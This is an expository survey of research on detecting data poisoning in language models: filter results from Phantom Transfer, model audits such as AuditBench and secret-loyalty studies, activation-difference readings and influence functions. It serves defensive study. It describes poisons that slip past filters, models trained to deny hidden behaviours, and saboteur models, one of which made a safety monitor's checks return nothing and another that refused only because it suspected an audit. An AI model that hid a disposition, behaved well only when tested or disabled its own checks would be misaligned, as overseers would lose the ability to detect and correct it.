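Researchers can score a filter only when they know which documents are poisoned, and few have done so for poisons made of harmless documents. The fullest test so far is *Phantom Transfer*, which Draganov and colleagues published in February 2026 and have since revised. They simulated an AI company fine-tuning a model on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 requests with answers. They used Alpaca's requests to make the sets of ordinary-looking short answers described earlier, each slanted towards one of the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin. They trained four models on these sets: GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini from OpenAI, Gemma-3 from Google and OLMo-2 from the Allen Institute for AI.

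After training, each model answered about 50 versions of the request "Name your favourite ...". Models trained on the unfiltered poison named the target 51% of the time, averaged over the 16 combinations of target and model. Models trained on comparable clean answers named it 0.25% of the time. A filter that worked would bring the poisoned models' rate close to the clean models' rate.

The researchers tried eleven defences that act on the data before training. One deletes a random tenth of the examples and serves only as a baseline, showing how much random removal changes the results. They studied two of the others most closely, testing an uninformed and an informed version of each.

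The word-frequency filter divides each word's share of the suspect data by its share of a reference set, then removes every example containing a word whose ratio is above a threshold. The uninformed version used Alpaca's original answers as the reference, with a threshold low enough to catch rare words but high enough to flag only about 5% of Dolly, another public instruction dataset. The informed version used clean answers produced in the same way as the poisoned ones as the reference, so the two sets differed only in the poison.

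The other filter uses GPT-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge. The uninformed judge reads up to 1,000 random examples, decides whether the set contains poison and what the poison is for, and writes a short description of what to remove. It then checks every example against that description. The informed judge instead receives a full account of the target and method. Both versions judge examples one at a time, so the judge compares documents only while it reads the sample.

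### Poisons that the filters caught

The researchers first tested the filters on poisons from earlier work. One was a conventional set in which every poisoned example contains the nonsense word "BadMagick". Both filters caught every poisoned example without hints. The word-frequency filter raised no false alarms. The judge flagged 6% of the clean examples, but these were misaligned in other ways, so flagging them was hardly a mistake. A pointwise filter could have done as well, since the word appears in each poisoned example.

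The Hitler set is the closest thing in the study to a poison made of scattered facts. Both informed filters removed all of it. The word-frequency filter flagged no clean examples, and the judge flagged 0.07% of them.

The word-frequency result is less impressive because the filter probably caught the trigger rather than the theme. The Hitler answers all share one unusual format, and the researchers built a clean reference by separating out the poison with rules such as the presence of answer tags. A filter that counts words would find those tags whether the answers described Hitler or Napoleon. A version of the set without the formatting would be a better test.

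The judge's success is harder to dismiss, because a language model can recognise a liking for Wagner as a hint once the defender has named Hitler. But none of the clean examples in this set are personal answers. In a corpus where thousands of people discuss their favourite composers, the judge would have to distinguish planted praise of Wagner from real praise.

The paper by Betley and colleagues that introduced the Hitler data also includes a set about Israeli dishes. On this set, the informed word-frequency filter caught none of the poison and the informed judge caught all of it, and neither raised a false alarm. A plausible reason is that the words in the poisoned examples are also common in the clean ones, so no single word stands out. The choice of dishes does stand out, and the judge was set up to look for it.

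Filters that get no hints can also do very well when poisoned examples share a visible pattern. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes such a filter for data that pair images with text. Averaged over 19 attack set-ups, it caught 98% of the poisoned pairs and flagged 5% of the clean ones, while the best rival caught 47% and flagged 23%. After filtering, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 set-ups. The share of clean data the filter removed varied between set-ups and was 16% in one of them.

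### The poison that got through

On the short answers, neither filter flagged more than 6% of the poison for any target. The word-frequency filter flagged between 4% and 5.5% of each poisoned set, whether informed or not, and 3.6% of a clean set. The uninformed judge flagged between 0.1% and 1.2% of the poison but 7.8% of the clean set. These two figures come from different rules, because the judge writes a new description for each dataset, but it found nothing useful in either case. The informed judge flagged more than the uninformed one for every target, from 1.4% of the pro-Catholic set to 5.8% of the pro-British one, but it flagged more than the word-frequency filter only on the pro-British set.

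Judging by the examples it removed, the word-frequency filter mostly reacted to the formatting of computer code. The uninformed judge removed examples that seemed dangerous, such as a randomly generated password and an invented headline about an actor's death. The informed judge removed examples with a faint link to the target, such as a forecast of sunshine in Los Angeles from the pro-Reagan set.

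The table gives the percentage of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers that still named the target after each defence. GPT-4.1 Mini is the only model for which the researchers report every defence.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 76 | 65 | 46 | 63 |
| Random tenth removed | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 | 60 |
| Word frequency, uninformed | 72 | 84 | 59 | 36 | 63 |
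| Word frequency, informed | 68 | 84 | 57 | 34 | 61 |
| Judge, uninformed | 74 | 62 | 47 | 34 | 54 |
| Judge, informed | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 | 50 |
| Activation clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 | 50 |
| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 | 63 |
| SPECTRE | 56 | 82 | 57 | 36 | 58 |
| Isolation forest | 50 | 68 | 76 | 32 | 57 |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 | 32 |
| Paraphrasing | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 | 33 |

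SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by first estimating what clean data look like, using statistics that outliers can't easily distort. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the points that are separated from the rest in the fewest splits.

Most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. Each figure comes from one training run and about 50 answers, so chance can move it by seven points or more. The averages over all four models are steadier and show the same pattern. The effect averaged 51% with no defence, 56% after a random tenth of the data was removed, and 48% with the informed judge.

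Paraphrasing did the most, at 36%. In this defence, GPT-5.1-mini reworded every answer, turning the "bin liners" of the pro-British set into "trash bags". About 70% of the effect survived, which is surprising because rewording should destroy any signal that depends on particular words.

A related set-up gave similar results. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models acquired a preference for dolphins or eagles from faithful paraphrases of other text. The effect was about as large when the text contradicted the preference as when it was unrelated, and strict content checks did not prevent it. The evidence so far covers only cases in which the same model wrote the data and learned from them. It suggests that defenders who paraphrase a corpus should choose the rewriting model carefully, since that model may add its own dispositions.

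The researchers trained the classifier, a small Gemma model, on 12,000 labelled examples from each of five classes (the clean data and the four poisons). No real defender would have these labels. The researchers then discarded every document that the classifier did not label clean, which eliminated the Stalin effect and left the other three at between 34% and 56%. The classifier labelled only 40% of new examples correctly, but guessing would give 20%, so individual documents do carry a weak signal.

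A weak signal in each document adds up over a batch. Suppose a classifier gives one poison's label to 40% of that poison's documents and to 20% of clean ones. A batch of 100 poisoned documents would get about 40 of these labels. A clean batch would get about 20, with a standard deviation of 4, so the poisoned batch stands out by five standard deviations. A defender with a sample of this poison could probably recognise a second delivery of it, but the method would help little against a poison nobody has seen before.

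### Themes without words and defenders without hints

The informed judge succeeded when someone could put the shared theme into words, such as "answers that fit Hitler's life" or "Israeli dishes", and on the reconstructed coded data described earlier, where the description included the code. It missed at least 94% of the short answers, even though their description was equally detailed and included the target's name and a list of indirect signs.

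In a companion post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) say that they themselves don't know what the poison is. It isn't confined to examples linked to the target, since the effect remains after those are removed, or to particular phrasings, since the effect mostly persists after paraphrasing. In the discussion below the post, one of them says a satisfying answer should let someone tell whether a dataset is poisoned without knowing the target in advance. Even the judge's success on the Hitler set doesn't meet that standard.

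Clustering does no better when the signal is a writing style. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the trigger is the emotional style of a whole sentence. CUBE, a defence that uses clustering to find poisoned examples, ranked them no better than chance because the restyled sentences were similar in meaning to the clean ones.

In the study by Draganov and colleagues, every filter that removed an aggregate-only poison was informed, meaning it had been told what to look for. Uninformed filters succeeded only on "BadMagick", and the researchers report no results for them on the Hitler and Israeli-dishes sets. A real defender would face facts scattered over many documents without knowing which facts to look for, and that situation remains largely untested.

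This would probably be difficult, because the judge reads only a sample, which would contain very little of a small poison. If a set the size of Alpaca contained 90 answers of the Hitler kind, the judge would have to read about 5,800 examples to see ten of them, and those ten unremarkable personal answers would be unlikely to attract attention. Methods that first gather similar documents should do better, but they haven't been tested on this kind of poison either.

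A defender can try to produce the hints from the data. Chen and colleagues built a forecasting system that reads part of a dataset and estimates how strongly the dataset pushes a model towards each kind of misbehaviour. They gave its scores to a classifier that judged single examples. With the scores, the classifier found more of the harmful examples in a mixed set, including some that both the classifier alone and OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. When they removed the flagged examples from UltraChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, models trained on the rest usually gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but tests in open conversation showed little benefit. The harmful examples were also individual samples of bad behaviour, which are easier to detect than facts that mean something only in combination.

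### How far the test reaches

Some of the failures in *Phantom Transfer* are less informative than they seem because the poisoned sets contained no clean examples. Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forests all look for a minority that differs from the rest of the data, and these sets had no such minority. *Phantom Transfer* also ran the methods on general-purpose text embeddings, whereas the original versions of activation clustering and spectral signatures use the activations of a model trained on the suspect data. It is still unknown how well the methods would find the same short answers in a mostly clean set.

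Measuring the effect that remains after filtering is also a harsh test of a filter when every document is poison, because deleting 90% of the set leaves a set that is all poison. The detection rates are therefore better evidence, and they are still poor. In practice, the sensible response to a fully poisoned set is to reject it, which needs only one correct verdict about the whole set. The uninformed judge tried to give such a verdict before it started filtering, but it described the wrong theme.

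Poison in a real set would usually be mixed with clean data, which may help the defender. Draganov and colleagues found that the effect depended on the poison's share of the training set, not on the number of poisoned examples. Earlier work on backdoors had found instead that a roughly fixed number of examples is enough. A comment on the companion post suggests that all the clean data in a mixture counteract a poison meant to shift behaviour broadly, but not a backdoor, because they don't contain its rare trigger.

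But diluting the poison with clean data is not a dependable defence. The researchers also made a version with a trigger, in which half the data were clean, and the effect survived both an informed judge and paraphrasing. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned examples produced a backdoor only when combined with clean ones. They conclude that judging examples in isolation can underestimate what a dataset will teach.

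A test with a much smaller share of poison gave nearly as poor results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a different attack, which aims to extract private data from a model that many people help to train. The attack mixes 100 poisoned examples, written like ordinary questions and answers in their field, with about 5,000 clean ones. In most configurations, three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge found none of the poisoned examples. The best detector reached an F1 score of 0.378. This score combines the share of poisons caught with the share of flagged items that are poison, and 1 is perfect. Flagging everything would score about 0.04, so the detector did pick up some signal, but it still missed most of the poison.

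No human readers took part in the *Phantom Transfer* test. The researchers say the examples look harmless to them, but they did not ask anyone else to look for a pattern. A careful reader given 500 of the pro-British answers might notice something that a judge reading one at a time would miss, such as the word "lovely" appearing too often. However, it would be odd for a person to catch that pattern when the word-frequency filter had missed it.

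The target was also simple. The study measured a liking for a country, a religion or a politician through short, direct questions, and a model that names Reagan as its favourite president may not act in Reagan's interests. The researchers found a similar effect beyond sentiment. After training on 5,000 poisoned examples, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B claimed to be conscious in 56% of its answers to yes-or-no questions, compared with 16% after clean training, but they did not report any filter results for that poison. At Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied misalignment itself in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, and found that training data can pass a screen similar to those the company uses and still make a small research model misaligned.

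All these text results come from fine-tuning, where a defender has thousands of examples in one format and can often say what a normal one should look like. *Phantom Transfer* did not study pretraining. If the effect also depends on the poison's share of the data in pretraining, a slant of this kind would need a large part of a web corpus, which few poisoners could supply. Scattered facts with a trigger might need far less poison, and no one has yet tested a corpus-level filter against them at pretraining scale.

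## Auditing the trained model for an unexpected disposition

An audit of the trained model can find a poison that a search of the data missed, because a slant that no reader can see in a short training answer may be obvious when the model is asked about its favourites.

The audit also has to come before tracing, because training-data attribution needs a query, which is the output or set of outputs whose origin the defender wants to know. For example, if an auditor finds that the model names Ronald Reagan whenever someone asks for its favourite president, those answers can serve as the query. Published audits often count suspicion alone as a success, but tracing requires the auditor to name the disposition, or at least to collect prompts that bring it out, which happens much less often.

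### Asking the model

The audit that takes the least work is to ask the model a list of questions. Draganov and colleagues asked four of the models they had trained on pro-Reagan short answers, including "What's your favorite thing?" and "Who or what is your loyalty towards?". A GPT-5 judge read each model's answers together, decided whether something was off, and explained why. The researchers repeated this with models trained on a version of the data with a trigger, which makes them favour Catholicism when the prompt hints at Reagan. The control was an unpoisoned Gemma-3 model. The table gives the percentage of evaluations with each outcome.

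| Model | No trigger: something is off | No trigger: slant recognised | No trigger: Reagan mentioned | With trigger: something is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemma-3 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| OLMo-2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean control | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The judge suspected every poisoned model without a trigger, but it usually couldn't tell what was wrong with them. It also suspected the clean model in 30% of evaluations. That clean model is a Gemma model, so it is a fair control only for Gemma-3, and the judge might also have found a clean GPT-4.1 odd. The questions also suited this poison unusually well, because it changes the model's favourites and two of the questions asked about favourites and loyalties. On the models with a trigger, the judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The questions contained no hint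 of Reagan, so they were unlikely to bring out the planted disposition.

A model may also have learned to deny its disposition. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and half from invented documents that describe it. At first, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on transcripts on about 9%. After the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%. An attacker who can only add documents to a corpus has less control over a model than these researchers had, so a poisoned model may be easier to question than their hardest ones.

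### Making the model continue a text

An auditor can write the first words of the model's reply, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish the sentence. This technique, called prefilling, requires an interface that supports it, so the *Phantom Transfer* audits could not use it on OpenAI's models. The judge in those audits found something suspicious in 60% of evaluations of the pro-Reagan Gemma-3 model and in all evaluations of OLMo-2, compared with 40% for the control, but its explanations never mentioned Reagan.

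The auditor can also sample text from the model outside the assistant's role. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of a reply. In text completion, it continues plain text with no chat format. A model that has learned to hide a disposition in its replies may not hide it in these outputs.

User sampling is especially interesting for poisons with a trigger, because triggers appear in the user's messages. One *AuditBench* behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and to treat everyone else normally. An agent (a language model that plans its own steps and uses tools) rarely discovered this by chatting. But when the test models wrote user messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim, saw the difference, and identified the behaviour in 15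 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A model trained on the Hitler answers might similarly write user messages that contain the unusual formatting instruction, but none of these studies tried this on a poison of that kind.

### Sending an agent to investigate

An agent can hold hundreds of conversations and follow up on anything strange. In the main *AuditBench* experiment, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

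With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding prefilling, user sampling or text completion as a plain tool left the rate at about 35%. The same techniques raised it to between 52% and 58% when a second model wrote varied openings, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Sheshadri and colleagues found several reasons why the plain tools had not helped. For example, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and it often prefilled words that the model would probably have written anyway.

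Some tools lowered the agent's success rate. With one that adjusted the model's activations to make it more honest, the rate fell to 22.3%. Models adjusted this way often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults. The models' training mattered as much as the tools did. Averaged over the tools, agents identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had been trained less strongly against confessing. They identified it in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from transcripts and had been trained more strongly against confessing.

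These rates are generous because the agent could submit ten guesses and succeed if only one was right. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the study has no false positive rate. An agent that always submits ten guesses would also submit ten for a clean model.

Draganov and colleagues used Petri, an open-source agent that expands a short starting instruction into a long conversation and has another model score the transcript from 0 to 10 for how much it needs attention. Under Petri's standard instructions, the four pro-Reagan models scored between 6.2 and 7.8, and the clean control scored 6.4. When Petri was instructed to look for favouritism, the four models scored between 4.0 and 6.4, and the control scored 4.5. Models with a trigger were just as hard to distinguish from the control. Sheshadri and colleagues note that Petri's standard instructions mostly concern opportunities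 for serious sabotage. Mild enthusiasm for a former president would not stand out in such conversations.

### How much the auditor knows in advance

In a real audit, nobody tells the auditor what to look for. Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how much this matters in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen-2.5 model to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models were trained to encourage users to act on extreme views, but only when acting on them would benefit the politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met this condition and in at most one in 40 that did not.

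The researchers wrote audit prompts for five levels of knowledge and used five techniques, including questions, prefilling and user sampling. They made 30 attempts for each combination of level and technique.

| What the auditor knows | Detection with the five techniques |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
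| The politician, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on technique and model |
| Both the politician and the condition | Amounts to eliciting the behaviour directly |

Even knowing the condition did not help without the name. At the last level, Petri brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of 20 audits per model, but the smallest Qwen model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before any training, so an auditor who tested only the suspect model would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Comparing the results with those for other politicians was more useful. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the five techniques brought out loyalty to the right politician 18% of the time and to four alternatives 4% to 8% of the time.

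An auditor could in principle repeat this comparison for every plausible beneficiary and condition. With 100 beneficiaries, 50 conditions and 20 audits of each pair, this would take 100,000 audits per model. Lamerton and Roger suggest ranking the candidates by who would have a motive.

Their poison was not aggregate-only, since each poisoned conversation visibly shows the model urging extreme action. A language model that rated how concerning 100 random training conversations were therefore found it easily. When 12.5% of the data was poison, five of the seven highest-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of the three highest-rated was. The loyalty survived this dilution and became even harder to find by auditing the model, so only inspecting the data revealed the poison in this case. A poison made of harmless documents, with an equally narrow condition, could pass both checks,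 and the versions of *Phantom Transfer* with a trigger come close.

### Telling saboteurs from benign models

A false alarm in an audit can lead a company to discard a good model, so a fair test of an audit has to include benign models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a lighter version of Anthropic's usual pre-release audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, without training them to hide it. The two benign variants had extra knowledge about the company, and one had also been trained on documents about the character Anthropic wants its models to have.

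Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models without knowing which were saboteurs. Bowman classified all of them correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. One saboteur had supposedly fixed a crashing safety monitor by making its checks return nothing.

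Petri's scores and summary reports alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and almost always flagged those conversations individually, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the evidence. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Both benign variants misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5, so using that model as the control would have made the saboteurs stand out at once, but it would also have made the benign variants look bad.

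To detect a slanted model, an auditor has to compare averages over many answers, because a single friendly mention of Britain doesn't reveal a slant the way one blatant act exposes a saboteur. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues say that models whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would need the same kind of analysis, and that they have not seen their automated auditors do it effectively.

Auditing is harder when a model suspects it is being tested. In one transcript, a saboteur model received an unauthorised request to release another model. In its private reasoning, it stated its goal of sabotage and considered whether the request was a test, in which case refusing might build trust and allow more freedom for sabotage later. It refused, and an auditor who saw only the reply would have counted that as good behaviour. The researchers had not trained any of the models to recognise audits,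 and they list this as a limit of their result. A trigger similarly hides a poisoned model's bad behaviour from auditors, without any reasoning about tests.

### Comparing the model before and after training

A defender who still has the earlier model can give it and the trained model the same prompts and compare their responses. This excludes quirks that the earlier model already had. It would also reveal a slant if the auditor happened to choose the right kind of prompt. Fifty questions about favourites are plenty to reveal slants as strong as those in *Phantom Transfer*.

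Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested this comparison for companies that sell fine-tuning. Their agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, had access to the customer's dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. It audited eight attacks and five benign fine-tunes 20 times each, giving a risk score from 0 to 10 each time. They used a threshold on this score to flag models.

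The attacks came from earlier research and included data that teach the model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, insecure code with and without a trigger, number sequences generated by a misaligned teacher model, and a set with only 1% adversarial examples. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of these datasets, and in the 1% set it flagged only non-adversarial examples. The benign fine-tunes used datasets including Alpaca, a protein dataset and text in Kashmiri.

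The agent could read examples, question both models, and run a benchmark that measured how many of 330 harmful requests a model would answer. It could also tailor the benchmark to the data, for instance by adding a suspected trigger to each request. Its other tools summarised the whole dataset in chunks and ran Python code. The table gives the share of attack audits flagged at three false positive rates.

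| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
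| Data, questions, tailored benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models was almost useless without access to the data, which the agent used to decide what to try. With the data, the agent could work out a cipher from a few examples, send a harmful request in it, and see that the fine-tuned model answered while the original gave only a confused reply. The summaries revealed the set with 1% adversarial examples, which the agent tended to miss when it read examples one by one.

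More tools did not always help, because they also raised the scores of benign models. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and the Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. A capable auditor finds such weaknesses and can sometimes persuade a benign model to misbehave. The threshold then has to rise to limit false positives, and some real attacks score below it. We can probably learn little about Python from the drop to 4.2% and the recovery to 56.2%. There were only 100 benign audits, so a 1% false positive rate allows a single false alarm, and a few high scores decide the result. At a 5% false positive rate, the two sets of tools perform almost equally. All 100 benign audits also came from five models, so the false positive rate among a varied group of honest customers is still uncertain, and even 1% could be a burden for them.

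Repeating the audit helped more reliably. When agents could only read the data and question the model, a single agent caught 5.6% of attacks. A further agent that read ten audits of the same model and then investigated for itself caught 49.4%, with no false positives. A single audit cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120.

The attack most relevant to poisons that show only across many documents is the dataset of numbers generated by a misaligned teacher model, because its text gives no hint of the effect. This attack had the lowest detection rate, and when it was flagged, it was often because the agent mistook harmless instructions to reply only with numbers for an attempt to get around safeguards. The audit was also designed to find harmful answers, so a model that favors one country might get a low score even if the agent noticed the preference.

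### Reading the change in activations

Activations can show a change that no answer has yet revealed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model from before fine-tuning and one from after it on the same 10,000 web texts, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning data. They took the activations halfway through each network, at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the difference over all the texts:

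difference at position j = average of (activation after − activation before)

They read this list of numbers in two ways. The first converts it into the words the model associates with it. The second, called steering, adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates whatever the training changed. For a Qwen model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences, the associated words included "cat" and "kitty". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote one that featured cat-themed coffee.

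A GPT-5 agent given these readings and five questions per model identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. An agent without the readings did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The standard for success was low, since naming the general topic was enough. The agent with the readings gave a detailed, mostly correct description for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% without them.

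The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can improve its predictions in training through a constant bias towards cakes, which then also appears on unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along the difference with its value in the earlier model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary web text in two of them.

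If this explanation is right, dilution should remove the trace, and it mostly did. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about false facts and mixed in web text. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above the level for naming the topic. The models' belief in the false facts also weakened, clearly in Llama but much less in the other two. A model can therefore keep a disposition after losing the trace that would have exposed it. Chat training on many subjects left little or no trace.

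The method is unlikely to carry over to a poison diluted in a pretraining corpus. It failed when half the data was on one subject, and 250 poisoned documents in a billion are a far smaller share, one in four million. A pretraining poison also leaves no obvious earlier model to compare against, unless the developer saved copies during training and the poison arrived between two of them. The method fits better where narrow data come last, as in a customer's fine-tuning job. It worked there even when the earlier model was the one from before chat training, so that the comparison also included everything chat training had changed. Draganov and colleagues suggest trying the method on poisons like theirs but report no result. All of their examples are short as well as sharing the slant, and their shortness might dominate the method's output.

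Tools that read only the finished model have done less well. In *AuditBench*, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The tools did help with some behaviours. In 16 runs each on one easy model, the chat-only agent spotted the model's hostility to AI regulation once, the agent with sparse autoencoder features spotted it 8 times, and the agent with activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words) spotted it 14 times.

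### Searching the training data with a hypothesis

An auditor who suspects a specific disposition can search the corpus much more effectively than a defender who doesn't know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means winning approval in training by means its developers did not intend, and to conceal that aim. Four teams of human auditors then looked for the aim without knowing what it was. Three of them found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Lamerton and Roger report that questioning the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

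In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play the same game, and interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning. Semantic search finds documents by meaning instead of exact words, so an auditor can type in a vague suspicion and read the closest matches. If those documents support the suspicion, the auditor knows what to test in the model.

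When a poison consists of scattered facts, an audit could show the defender what to look for in the training data. Suppose an audit of the model trained on the Hitler answers happened to include the formatting instruction that acts as the trigger, and Hitler's name came up. The defender could then give a judge the theme it needs to find those answers. It would be hard to get the name without knowing the trigger, though.

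When the poison gives the model a slant, knowing the name helps much less, as the informed judge's failure on the pro-Reagan answers showed. Searching a web corpus for Reagan would return thousands of innocent documents and give no sign of which ones had affected the model. For these poisons, the audit's most useful output is a set of prompts on which the model names Reagan, together with the earlier model's answers to the same prompts. The defender can use these as the query.

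## Tracing a disposition back to training documents: how the calculation works

Once an auditor has answers in which a model favours Ronald Reagan, they can use training-data attribution to score how much each training document contributed to those answers. Most attribution methods that work on large language models approximate the influence function, a formula from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017) applied to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

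### What removing one document would change

Koh and Liang ask what would change if one document had not been in the training set. The direct way to find out is to remove the document and retrain, but no defender could do that for each of a million documents. Koh and Liang's formula estimates the answer from a single trained model.

Training searches for the parameters θ (the model's weights) that make the average loss over all n documents as small as possible. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts document z. Now give one document a little extra importance, ε, so that training minimises

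average loss(θ) + ε·L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/n cancels the document's share of the average, which is the same as removing it.

The derivation needs two more objects. A gradient, written ∇, is a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how fast a quantity rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian, H, is a table of curvatures, showing how fast each slope of the average loss changes as each parameter moves. At the lowest point of the average loss, every slope is zero. The extra term adds a slope of ε·∇L(z), so the parameters shift by some small amount Δ until the slopes are zero again. A shift of Δ creates a slope of about H·Δ, and the two have to cancel:

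H·Δ + ε·∇L(z) = 0, so Δ = −ε·H⁻¹·∇L(z)

The defender cares about behaviour, not parameters. Let f be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability that the model answers "Ronald Reagan". A small shift Δ changes f by about ∇f·Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of document z:

influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Removing the document changes f by about −influence(z)/n.

The query's gradient, ∇f, shows which changes to the parameters would strengthen the behaviour. The document's gradient, ∇L(z), shows which changes would make the model worse at predicting the document. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The inverse curvature, H⁻¹, adjusts for the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other documents, since one document can't move a parameter far when many others hold it in place.

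### An example with two parameters

Suppose a corpus has 100 documents, 90 about France and 10 about Iceland, and each document has a warmth rating from 0 to 10. A model has two parameters, its predicted warmth for each country. Its loss on a document is half the squared difference between prediction and rating, so training sets each parameter to that country's average rating, say 6 for France and 4 for Iceland. The query f is the sum of the two parameters, so its gradient is (1, 1).

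Ninety of the 100 documents affect the French parameter and the other ten affect the Icelandic one, so the parameters' curvatures are 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. No document affects both parameters, so multiplying by H⁻¹ means dividing each component by its parameter's curvature. The table compares a French document rated 7 with an Icelandic one rated 5. Each rating is one point warmer than the model's prediction.

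| | French document | Icelandic document |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Influence | 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 |
| Estimated change in f if removed | −0.0111 | −0.1000 |
| Actual change after retraining | −0.0112 | −0.1111 |

The two documents' gradients are the same size and align equally well with the query's gradient. The Icelandic document has nine times the influence because it is one of ten Icelandic documents, while the French document is one of ninety French ones. The estimate is less accurate for the Icelandic document because the calculation assumes a small change, and removing that document removes a tenth of the evidence.

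### Why the exact calculation is out of reach

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, which would fill 256 exabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang say that building and inverting the matrix takes about np² + p³ operations for n training examples and p parameters. They avoided this computation by approximating the product of ∇f and H⁻¹ in many small steps. The defender needs that product only once per query and can then multiply it by each document's gradient.

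The formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a large neural network, and H may not even have an inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual fix. It replaces H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, an approximation whose curvatures are never negative, and adds a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. With λ at 0.1 in the example, the French document's influence becomes 1 and the Icelandic one's falls from 10 to 5. Damping therefore reduces scores most in directions that few documents constrain, and a small poison with its own trigger probably acts in such a direction.

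The repair also changes what the score measures. According to Grosse and colleagues, the damped formula estimates how the finished model would shift if it learned a little more from the document while a penalty kept it close to its present weights and outputs. They expect it to miss large reorganisations during training. It may therefore not capture the step where a model has seen enough scattered clues to work out who its training answers describe.

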